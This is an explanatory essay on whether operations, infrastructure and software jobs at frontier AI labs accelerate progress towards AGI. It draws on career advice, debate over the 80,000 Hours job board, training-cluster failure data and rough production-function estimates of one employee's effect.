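# Does Working in Operations, Infrastructure or Software at an AI Lab Speed Up the Race to AGI?

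## What the question asks and why people disagree about it

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Each new model brings some capabilities progress, meaning improvement in what AI models can do rather than in how safe or controllable they are. The capabilities race is the competition among labs to build more capable models first, in which each lab's pace puts pressure on the others.

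Arguments about whether to work at an AI lab usually concern researchers, but a large part of the staff does not help design models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Technical teams' share of the workforce had fallen from 61% to 56% by then, according to the company's study of its own staff, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). That leaves about 2,300 people in sales, law, finance and other non-technical work.

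The number of support roles is probably higher still, because they include engineers who maintain computers or internal software, whom Anthropic presumably counts as technical. From here on, a support role means any job at a lab that involves neither designing and training models nor doing safety research.

People disagree about whether an operations, infrastructure or software job at an AI lab speeds up the race to AGI, and whether that should trouble anyone, because they define contributing differently and have different views on how fast AGI should be developed.

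### Is it bad if AGI comes sooner?

People worry about speed because nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI systems reliably safe, and finding out takes time. If AGI arrives a year earlier, researchers and governments have a year less to prepare. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, gives this as the main reason not to work at the labs.

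Some people inside the labs share the worry. On 9 September 2026 an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that public attention then surged, helped by chief executives of frontier companies who were also calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). According to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, though most of them do not yet rank the issue as extremely important. An office manager who shares the worry therefore holds a common view, though this does not prove it correct.

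Other people think sooner is better. Their simplest argument is that AGI might help cure diseases and relieve poverty, so each year of delay is a loss. A subtler argument is that moving faster now can make AI safer later. If AI research slowed for five years while chip factories kept running, researchers would have much more computing power when the pace picked up again, and models might go from harmless to dangerous with little in between. Specialists call this a hardware overhang. On this view, steady progress today gives society a series of weaker systems to study and adapt to.

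OpenAI has defended its fast commercial releases similarly, saying that society adapts better to AI that arrives in steps. 80,000 Hours grants that the general argument has some merit but finds it awkward coming from OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also pursuing large ventures to expand the supply of computing power. The argument favours moving faster only on the parts of AI other than hardware, and much of the supposed benefit is lost if labs push hardware forward too.

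Some people who agree that AGI is dangerous conclude that a careful lab ought to lead. They reason that if somebody is going to build it, it is better for that to be a company that tests for danger and warns the others. Anthropic presents itself this way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it applied to sell shares to the public, gives its public benefit purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. There is some evidence that a leading lab can get others to follow its example. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", a set of company rules for releasing more powerful systems safely, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created comparable frameworks within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them.

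But a lab has to stay at the front to have this influence, which means building more capable models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share filing by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. On the same reading, the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A careful lab in that position also speeds up the race. Its defenders have to argue that what it does with its lead is worth the acceleration, and people also disagree about whether any actual company has earned that trust.

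So the same fact about a job can count for or against it. If sooner is better, an accountant who hastens AGI has done some good. If a careful lab should lead, it matters which lab employs the accountant. The discussion below assumes that hastening AGI may be dangerous, because people who are uneasy about such jobs usually believe this. That assumption is not settled and still needs to be tested.

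The premise does not settle the question of the job either. Joe Carlsmith spent years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, leading a team whose hypotheses someone there summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He then left for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains. His new work bears directly on how a model behaves, but most support jobs do not, so the people who hold them need a different argument.

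### Three support jobs

It helps to have particular people in mind.

The payroll and office manager makes sure salaries go out on time, new employees have a desk and a laptop, and the building works. She never sees a model's code and could do the same job at a bank.

The cluster reliability engineer looks after a cluster, which is a large group of computers, often with many thousands of specialised chips, that work together to train a model or run experiments. Parts fail all the time. When one fails during a training run, the run may halt and resume from its last saved state, and the lab loses any work done since then. The engineer finds the faults, takes bad machines out of service and writes software that restarts runs quickly. He has no say in what the researchers train, but how well he does his job affects how much they get done in a week.

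The operations manager for a safety team does much the same work as the payroll and office manager, but for a small group that studies whether the company's models are safe. She hires for the group, manages its budget and argues with other departments for its share of computing time. She does no research herself, so hers is also a support role.

AI is changing all of these jobs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the staff study mentioned above, found that by August 2026 the AI agents working interactively with employees put in six hours for every hour the employees did. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Output per person also rose, with the company closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts.

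Companies normally add clerks, accountants and personnel staff as they grow. Anthropic tripled in size in a year but kept its clerical staff lean with the help of agent assistants, automated review and outsourced service requests, according to another Chinese report on the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). One administrative assistant had built an agent to handle scheduling and sort email. If that is typical, a payroll manager hired today supports more researchers than one hired in 2023 did, and if the lab didn't hire her, it might use software instead of hiring someone else.

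### Three senses of "contributing"

People who argue about these jobs often use the word "contribute" in different senses without noticing.

- Gross contribution is how much progress the work in a role produces, before asking who else would have done it.
- Counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happens if this person takes the job and what happens if they do not.
- The moral sense concerns responsibility. A person may share in the blame for what the company does because of the part they played in it. Philosophers call this complicity: moral responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, arising from one's part in it.

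A lab's payroll and office manager clearly contributes in the gross sense. The lab can't build new models unless somebody does her work, because its researchers would soon leave if they weren't paid.

In the counterfactual sense, the answer may be no, or the effect may be too small to measure, even though the lab needs the work done. As an invented example, suppose the lab has 2,000 researchers who each work 160 hours a month, or 320,000 hours in all. With her in charge, they lose a total of 40 hours a month to pay errors and office mix-ups. With the runner-up for the job in charge, they would lose 60. Her taking the job then gives the lab 20 extra research hours a month, about one part in 16,000. If the runner-up is just as good as she is, the lab gains nothing.

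The figures would change if the job would otherwise have stayed empty for six months, or if she is so good at hiring that the lab grows faster. They only illustrate that "the lab needs this work" and "the lab needs me" are separate claims.

Neither claim settles the moral question. She knows what the company is building, believes it may be dangerous, and is paid to help. Many people would say she shares some responsibility even if someone else would have run the same payroll. 80,000 Hours sees "a strong common-sense moral case" for refusing work one believes harmful, even where somebody else would certainly do it. Others would say that someone who only processes salaries is too far from the harm to share any blame, or that she can't be blamed if the outcome would have been the same without her. So she could answer yes, no and perhaps to the three questions without contradicting herself.

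Much of the public disagreement comes from people answering one of these questions with an argument about another. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, tells people considering refusing a safety job at a lab that someone just as good would take it and that OpenAI would not slow down at all. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) This is a claim about the counterfactual, and it could be entirely right without bearing on the moral question.

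The argument also applies only partly to support work. Halberstadt adds that the replacement would not care about existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. That indifference could spoil a safety researcher's work, which is a reason to take the job oneself, but it would hardly affect a payroll manager's. If her replacement would be equally good, taking the job does less harm, though that gives her no positive reason to take it. 80,000 Hours thinks poorly of the whole "someone else would do it" argument.

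The case of the safety team's operations manager is more complicated because safety work can also advance capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. Many researchers regard it as an alignment technique, but it also made models much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Her gross contribution to capabilities may therefore be larger than you would expect from her job title, even if her team lowers the risk on balance.

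### What 80,000 Hours advises

The best-known general advice on these jobs comes from 80,000 Hours, which holds that "the overwhelming majority of roles" at frontier companies probably accelerate progress towards the systems the companies want to build. Researchers and engineers do so directly. Others do so by promoting products, attracting investors or making the company more successful. 80,000 Hours lists marketing, design, communications, fundraising, sales, human resources and operations among these jobs. It recommends avoiding all of them unless one trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about them as a force for good.

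That warning therefore covers the payroll and office manager. It arguably applies more strongly to the cluster reliability engineer, because 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more computing power does most to bring powerful AI closer, and his job is to keep that computing power working. The operations manager for the safety team may be an exception, since 80,000 Hours guesses in a footnote that a role helping a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company is often helpful. It also makes exceptions for jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research and protecting models from theft.

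80,000 Hours calls it "pretty reasonable" to avoid work whose primary effect is acceleration, but does not think the rule always decides the matter. The case against support roles is about the direction of their effect, and includes no estimate of how much an HR manager or an accountant adds. The 80,000 Hours guide draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The survey it describes in most detail asked 22 people whether those who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. Their disagreement is useful evidence that the question is hard, but it is little help in judging a specific support job such as payroll manager.

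The position has also hardened. In the first version, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours called broad work on AI capabilities "probably harmful" overall, but thought that many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. When the new version came out in August 2024, Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that 80,000 Hours had decided in May to revise the guide because events since the first version had made it more concerned about work at these companies.

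The guide still carries those two dates. Later edits have been small, such as a mention of OpenAI's legal struggle over its structure continuing into 2025, and the list of leading companies still describes the summer of 2024. The organisation's wider outlook has changed more. According to the guide, the labs could succeed "potentially in the next few decades". In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* that it would concentrate on AGI because it thought the companies might plausibly build it by 2030. If that is right, a month of acceleration takes up a larger share of the remaining time, which strengthens the advice against support roles. But a new payroll manager would also have fewer years in which to speed up development.

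## Tracing how a support role reaches the models

The payroll and office manager, the cluster reliability engineer and the safety team's operations manager all do work that their lab needs, but their work leads to a better model in different ways. Someone considering a support job can trace how it would affect the models in four steps.

1. Write down what the job produces in an ordinary month and who receives it: a repaired machine, a signed contract, a laptop for a new colleague.
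2. Ask what the recipient does with it, and keep going until the chain arrives at an experiment, a training run or the release of a model.
3. Imagine that nobody does the job for three months. Find the first point where research would slow down, and guess how soon that would happen.
4. If the work leads to several places, divide the working week between them.

The third step only shows how much the lab depends on the work, since a real lab would find someone else long before three months were up. Most support jobs follow one of five routes:

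- Research throughput: maintaining the clusters, data pipelines and experiment tools that researchers use.
- Staff time: hiring people, paying them, and giving them offices and working computers.
- Money: selling, building products, managing finances and raising funds.
- Permission to operate: legal work, lobbying and communications.
- Protection: security, compliance and operations for safety teams.

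### Research throughput

The cluster reliability engineer's work has the shortest route to the models. OpenAI's *Site Reliability Engineer, Frontier Systems Infrastructure* (2025) advertises a job much like his, paying $255,000 to $490,000 a year plus shares. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*, a posting for similar work, describes the team's mission as keeping supercomputers "reliable and efficient during the training of the frontier models". If everyone in such jobs stopped work, research would slow within hours or days, as soon as something broke that the automatic systems couldn't fix.

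**Why training runs stop.** The chips in a training cluster are usually graphics processors (GPUs). Each handles part of the data or part of the model, and they usually have to exchange results before any of them can begin the next step, so if one GPU fails, the whole run stops.

*FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, puts the typical time between failures for a single GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. At the midpoint of that range, a run on 30,000 GPUs would lose one about every three hours. Network links fail too, and *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably fail for the first time in under half an hour.

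The standard example is Meta's Llama 3, whose figures date from 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same share for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU computation had fallen from the leading cause of interruptions to the fourth, which the paper attributes partly to engineers isolating bad chips more aggressively.

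Other faults are harder to find because nothing visibly breaks. A chip or cable may keep working but slow down, which makes every other chip wait for it. A chip may also produce wrong numbers. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had jumped to enormous values.

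Engineers also stop training runs on purpose, restarting a job to change its code or data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these restarts made up 17% of the incidents counted at the Chinese company over three months.

**How a run resumes.** A checkpoint is a run's saved state. According to *MoFa* (2025), it holds the model's parameters, the state of the procedure that adjusts them, and the seeds of the random number generators. After a failure, a person or program has to notice it, find and replace the faulty machine, reconnect all the machines, and load the last checkpoint.

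Wan and colleagues report that when a failure produces a clear error message, noticing it takes about a minute and finding the faulty machine takes two to fifteen. If the job hangs, it may produce no message for 30 or 60 minutes.

The work lost since the last checkpoint averages half the gap between checkpoints, because a failure is equally likely at any point in the gap. *PHOENIX* (2026) uses this to model the cost of failures. If we ignore the time spent saving, the model comes to:

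share of time spent on new training ≈ T / (T + R + C/2)

Here T is the average time between failures, R is the time a restart takes, and C is the time between checkpoints. Suppose a run fails every 180 minutes, takes 10 minutes to restart and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. It spends 88% of its time (180/205) on new training. If the engineer halves the restart time and saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes, the share rises to 95%, and the same chips do about 8% more training.

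But he can't save every few seconds, because a checkpoint often runs to terabytes and writing it slows the run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that reloading after a restart on a production cluster of 504 GPUs used only 21.5% of the storage's maximum reading speed. That suggests better software could shorten restarts without faster hardware.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a company that releases its models openly, gives an unusually detailed account of how much paid computing time becomes training. One run lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, and 77.0% of that time went on steps that the final model kept. The run had to recover 103 times. The median recovery reached its first new step in under ten minutes, but the run then needed most of an hour to get back close to full speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before reaching that speed. Expired login credentials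 caused one of the crashes.

For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection's engineers relaunched the run with all their fixes so far, such as better alert thresholds and hardware checks. The productive share of time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The fixes probably account for only part of that rise, because Reflection counted as unproductive 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes. If those days all fell before the relaunch, excluding them would raise the earlier share to about 81%, and the gain in training from the same machines would be about 15% rather than a quarter.

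| Training run | GPUs | Share of time spent on useful training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | over 90% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| Reflection AI, whole run | 6,144 | 77.0% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Reflection AI, after the fixes | 6,144 | 92.3% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
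| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, every GPU restarts after a failure | about 100,000 | 44% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, only the affected group restarts | about 100,000 | 80% | Salpekar and colleagues |

The companies don't all count lost time the same way, so small differences between rows mean little, but the drop at 100,000 GPUs is real. At that size Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a full restart takes 10, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training. To reduce the loss, they split the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and catches up later while the others continue training. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and gave about 1.8 times as much training from the same chips.

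This is strong evidence that infrastructure work contributes to capabilities in the gross sense. Without this kind of engineering, a lab that bought 100,000 GPUs would waste more than half of the GPUs' time. But whole teams produce these gains, and one engineer's share is much smaller.

Even during the steps it executed, Reflection's run averaged only 18% of the chips' theoretical peak speed. Multiplying that by the 77% gives about 14% as the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity that went into the finished model. No run gets near 100% of peak speed, but ByteDance reached 55% while training a simpler kind of model on 12,288 GPUs, so engineers may still be able to improve efficiency considerably.

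Experiment tools matter for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards it for succeeding. Reflection's engineers built a service that gives each attempt its own disposable computer environment. When these environments start slowly, the attempts finish late and the chips used to train the model on them may sit idle. OpenAI advertised a job on this stage of training in *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* (2026), and wants the person hired to keep its training runs "fast, reliable, and unblocked". The job is in the research department, and the team also decides what goes into the final run, so it is debatable whether this is a support role.

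Automation is changing this work too. In a four-week reinforcement learning run, Reflection's systems handled 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help. Engineers in such jobs therefore contribute mostly through the recovery software they write, which keeps working after they leave.

### Staff time and hiring

The payroll and office manager's work reaches the models through other people's working hours, as does IT support. In 2023 OpenAI advertised a very ordinary IT support job, on a team that looked after Mac computers, the local network and the audio-visual equipment.

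If nobody did this work, a researcher with a broken laptop would lose a day, and a new employee might lose a week. If nobody ran payroll, research would slow soon after the first missed payday. In both cases, progress slows because researchers spend their time on something other than research.

Recruiting affects the models more slowly. If it stopped, current projects would carry on, perhaps slightly faster because researchers would have fewer interviews to conduct. The loss would come months later, when planned projects had nobody to run them. A recruiter who gets a researcher to start two months early has added two months of research, far more than repairing a laptop adds. She is therefore close to the models if she fills research posts, but about as far from them as the accountants if she fills accounting posts.

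### Money

OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Reliability* belongs to a team that works to "bring OpenAI's technology to consumers and businesses", although the title sounds like the cluster engineer's job. If nobody did it, OpenAI's products would presumably break down more often. Research would slow only once lost sales left the company with less to spend on R&D compute, the computing power used for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. That might take a year or more, and investors could replace the lost revenue in the meantime.

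Sales and finance jobs follow the same path. Fundraising has a more direct effect, because a funding round that closes three months late may delay an order for chips by three months. 80,000 Hours thinks that work on products and on improving models after their main training adds less to fundamental progress than building larger models does. But it adds that good products attract investment, which can fund that progress. It is hard to estimate how much research the extra money buys.

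Product work could also help improve models without bringing in revenue. OpenAI's reliability team aims to "learn from deployment", and anything the company learns from how people use its models could help it improve the next one.

### Permission to operate

Labs also need governments, courts and the public to let them keep operating. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic advertised for a "National Security Policy Lead" with at least ten years' experience, based in San Francisco or Washington. National security policy was a current issue for the company, which broke with the US Defense Department that year over the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reports.

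If nobody did the legal and policy work, researchers might not notice for a long time. Progress would slow when a court barred the lab from using some of its training data, a new law delayed a release, or a local authority refused permission for a data centre. Such events are uncommon, but one of them could set the lab back more than years of laptop problems.

This work can also slow the race, for example if a lobbyist wins stricter rules for all labs. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at the labs often do useful work, and credits them with contributing to an American executive order on safe AI. It also warns of a conflict of interest, because these people help write the rules for their own employer and its competitors. It considers communications work helpful only if the company itself is helpful.

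### Work that protects or restrains

Security staff protect a lab's models from theft. Compliance staff check that the lab follows the law and its own rules, and safety-team operations staff help safety researchers get their work done. A typical posting in this area, from Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, is Anthropic's for a "Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Cyber Harms", which pays $285,000 to $330,000 a year. The person hired would "lead enforcement strategy", which in this field means acting against people who use the models for hacking.

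Leaving the enforcement job empty might not slow progress. If the lab would release a new model even without protection against hackers, the vacancy only makes the world more dangerous. But if the lab would hold the model back until protection was ready, filling the job brings the release forward. An applicant can ask whether a missing safeguard has ever caused the lab to postpone a launch. If it has, the job both reduces harm and speeds up releases.

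Much the same is true of the safety team's operations manager. If she left and nobody replaced her, safety research would slow first. Capabilities research would slow only if it relied on her team's results, or if the company refused to release a model before her team finished its tests.

The case for taking a job at a lab one distrusts is clearest for security work. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is. A stolen model could let a competitor or a hostile government catch up with the leading lab almost immediately, which would make the race worse.

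### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours gives career advice and runs a job board, so its staff have to judge actual postings. In May 2023 a critic who writes as Remmelt emailed them to object to several listings, including IT support and full-stack engineering at OpenAI, and product management and prompt engineering at Anthropic. (A full-stack engineer builds both the user-facing pages of a web application and the systems behind them.) Remmelt argued that such jobs helped the labs grow commercially and seemed far removed from safety.

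The staff removed one listing, for a full-stack engineer on OpenAI's human data team, saying it now looked more focused on capabilities than the posting they had originally listed. When Remmelt published the complaint in February 2024, IT support and senior software engineering jobs were still on the board. 80,000 Hours then took down Anthropic's prompt engineering job, saying it fell below the current standard for inclusion. It defended its general approach, replying that working at a lab could be the best next step for some readers, even in a role outside safety.

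Conor Barnes, who runs the board, has quoted the rule behind this, under which a listing may qualify because it helps people "develop the career capital" to work on important problems later. Career capital means skills, contacts and credentials. Remmelt wanted to know what each job did for the lab, while 80,000 Hours also counted what it did for the applicant's later career. An IT support job could teach someone a great deal and still help OpenAI grow.

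The argument resumed that summer, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) called for the removal of all OpenAI listings, partly because the company had promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power and, in Raemon's view, had not come close to delivering it. Barnes replied that the job board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, which ruled out IT support. Barnes defended the security jobs by arguing that even a reckless company would want to keep its models from leaking, and that the world was better off if it succeeded.

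Anthropic's listings fared better, and Remmelt counted 33 of them in July 2024. In August the board revised its note on jobs at the frontier labs, replacing a mention of "considerations" about working there with a warning of "concerns about doing harm". Barnes later described a policy of not posting capabilities roles at frontier companies, though critics thought some of the remaining listings broke it.

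80,000 Hours had dropped all OpenAI jobs except protection work, which fits its written advice. Raemon's remaining complaint, about whether anyone outside the company could tell which jobs were protection work, was harder to answer.

### How the sorting goes wrong

Raemon's example was a researcher's job on OpenAI's Alignment Science team. Its listed duties included "writing performant and clean code for ML training", which would suit a capabilities job equally well. Raemon thought it was 60% likely to be mainly a capabilities role. Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team's purpose, but said the decision would change if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its goals were restated with less about safety. An applicant could use the same two checks.

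Job titles are even less reliable than team descriptions. OpenAI's posting for a *Full-Stack Software Engineer, Compute Foundations* is on the research route, even though the job is to build web-based tools. The tools are for answering questions about the company's supercomputers, and the job is in the team that gets those machines working "for frontier model training". The "Reliability" engineer who keeps products running is mainly on the money route. Pay doesn't separate the jobs either. OpenAI's reinforcement learning infrastructure job had a top base salary of $445,000, the same maximum it offered a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

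Many teams also serve several purposes. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Hardware Health* works on a team that finds and repairs faulty machines for both "production and research workloads". An engineer there may not know whether a repaired GPU will be used to answer customers' questions, train the next model or run a safety experiment. One reasonable estimate is to divide the engineer's effort in the same proportions as the lab divides its chips. If safety research gets 5% of the chips, about 5% of the engineer's work supports safety.

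That method fails when the same training run does both. The OpenAI team that trains agents with reinforcement learning works on factuality and calibrated thinking, which should make a model more trustworthy, and also on memory and the use of outside tools, which make it more capable. Infrastructure staff can't speed up one kind of work without speeding up the other.

Duties can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of labs suggesting other roles to people who applied for risk-reducing jobs, and it advises employees to notice when a role changes and to act on it. A role can also change without a formal transfer. A safety team's operations manager might agree to help with a product launch for two weeks and find a year later that launches take up half her time. If she traced the job only when she accepted the offer, she would still think of it as safety work. The four steps are therefore worth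 repeating every six months or so, using the employee's calendar rather than the job description.

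## Estimating how much one more employee speeds up research

Tracing how a job affects the models shows whether it speeds up or slows down research, but not by how much. To estimate that, you need a rule for how much more research a lab gets from more people and computers, which economists call a production function. Even a very rough one helps, because the first thing to find out is whether one employee moves a lab forward by minutes, days or months.

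### Research from people and computers

The simplest rule in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = constant × labour^a × compute^b

Labour is the number of researchers and compute is the lab's R&D compute. The exponents a and b are the output elasticities of labour and compute. Each is the percentage by which research output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. If a is 0.4, 1% more researchers produce only about 0.4% more research, because they share the same machines. If a and b also add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles research output, but doubling only the researchers raises it by about 32%.

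Nobody has measured these elasticities directly at a frontier lab. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) infers them from how labs divide their research budgets. If a lab could get more research by moving money from chips to salaries, it should do so until the last dollar buys the same amount of research either way. At that point, each input's elasticity equals its share of the research budget. If a lab misjudges the balance, its budget shares will be wrong, but they still show how much it believes each input is worth.

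Researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to a 2024 estimate. That would put the labour elasticity near 0.33.

Researchers' pay may well be a smaller share of research spending now. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppose Anthropic spends that evenly over ten years and uses a third of the computing power for research. That is about $27 billion a year. If it also employs 3,000 researchers at a million dollars each per year, their pay comes to $3 billion, a tenth of the $30 billion total. Apart from the $800 billion, these inputs are invented, but they show how an elasticity of 0.1 is possible.

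80,000 Hours takes the labs' high salaries and fast hiring as a sign that they are short of talent. That could be true even if a lab spends more on chips than on all its researchers, because one more researcher may still be worth far more than a million dollars to it.

### Can more computing power make up for fewer people?

Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticities stay the same however the mix of people and chips changes. A more flexible rule, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, drops that assumption:

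research output = [g × compute^r + (1 − g) × labour^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here g is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to people by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a lab with more chips can manage with fewer people. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research. When σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra compute. When σ is 1, the rule becomes Cobb-Douglas.

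The main attempt to estimate σ is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They wanted to know whether AI systems that improve themselves would run short of chips. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, pay, research compute and the rental price of chips. They used these to measure how far the labs shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to pay.

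Their estimate of σ depended on how they measured compute. Using the raw amount, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. Their other checks gave values from 0.89 to 2.77. They then measured compute by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments had become more expensive relative to pay because models had grown so much, even though computing itself had become cheaper. This version gave −0.10, with a range of −0.77 to 0.13. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, so the estimate is best read as zero, which means that adding researchers doesn't speed up research unless the lab can also run more experiments.

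It is hard to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. If the true proportion changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also count operations staff as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

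The value of σ hardly matters for estimating one person's effect this year. One person barely changes the mix of researchers and compute, so today's elasticity is enough. But σ determines how that elasticity will change as compute per researcher grows. Suppose the labour elasticity is 0.4 today and compute per researcher grows tenfold. If σ is 2.58, the elasticity falls to about 0.14, because chips take over work that people used to do. If σ is 0.5, it rises to about 0.87, because people become the scarce input. The change would probably be gradual, since lab staff have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

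### Two jobs worked through

For someone who saves researchers time, the estimate needs three inputs:

fractional speed-up = labour elasticity × (researcher-equivalents added ÷ research staff)

An employee who frees 160 hours of researchers' time a month adds one researcher-equivalent. If the payroll and office manager frees 32 hours a month, she adds 0.2 of a researcher. At a lab with 3,000 research staff and a labour elasticity of 0.4, that would speed up research by 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.0027%. A year has 525,600 minutes, so she would bring a year's progress forward by about 14 minutes.

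The estimate for the cluster reliability engineer uses the compute elasticity instead of the labour elasticity, and the percentage by which he raises usable compute instead of the staff ratio. If the elasticity is 0.6 and he raises usable compute by 0.1%, research goes 0.06% faster. That brings a year's progress forward by about 5 hours, more than twenty times her effect.

A recruiter could fall between them. If she gets ten researchers a year to start two months earlier, she adds 1.7 researcher-years, which speeds up research by about two hours.

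All these inputs are illustrative, but some can be checked. On the staff figures given earlier, Anthropic had roughly 2,970 technical employees in September 2026, which is close to the 3,000 researchers assumed here, but not all of them do research. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish the split between researchers and engineers, among other data. If only a third of Anthropic's technical staff do research, the office manager's figure triples to 42 minutes. With 3,000 researchers and the elasticity of a third from the 2024 cost estimate, the figure is about 12 minutes.

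The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input for the office manager | Low | Central | High | Progress brought forward per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour elasticity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 to 21 minutes |
| Research staff | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 42 to 7 minutes |
| Researcher-equivalents added | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 to 70 minutes |

The answer depends most on the number of researcher-equivalents, the one input with no published evidence. At the low value, she saves researchers about three hours a month, and at the high value, she saves them as many hours as one researcher works. For a month, she could record which researchers she helped and how long each problem would otherwise have taken them. This would improve the estimate more than another study of elasticities would.

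The estimate for the reliability engineer depends on how much usable compute he adds, which is uncertain. If he adds 0.01%, he speeds up research by about half an hour a year, and if he adds 1%, by more than two days. As a rough guide, engineers' fixes in the Reflection AI run described earlier yielded perhaps 15% more training from the same machines. If fifty engineers had shared the credit equally, each would account for 0.3%, or about 16 hours a year.

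But that was one large training run. If final runs use only a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, an engineer who improves only those runs adds a tenth as much to the total. Experiments are mostly smaller, so they should fail less often, and he could save less compute on them. On the other hand, a lab can't release a model until its final run ends. If a 90-day run goes 0.1% faster, it finishes about two hours sooner, whatever share of the chips it used.

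The estimate for the safety team's operations manager also depends on how much of her team's research improves capabilities. If she too frees up 0.2 of a researcher's time, and a quarter of the resulting work improves capabilities, she brings capabilities forward by about three and a half minutes.

These figures measure progress at one lab, and the date of AGI may move by less. Some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better ideas, and a lab that isn't in the lead may not affect when AGI first arrives. The figures also don't subtract what someone else would have contributed in the same job.

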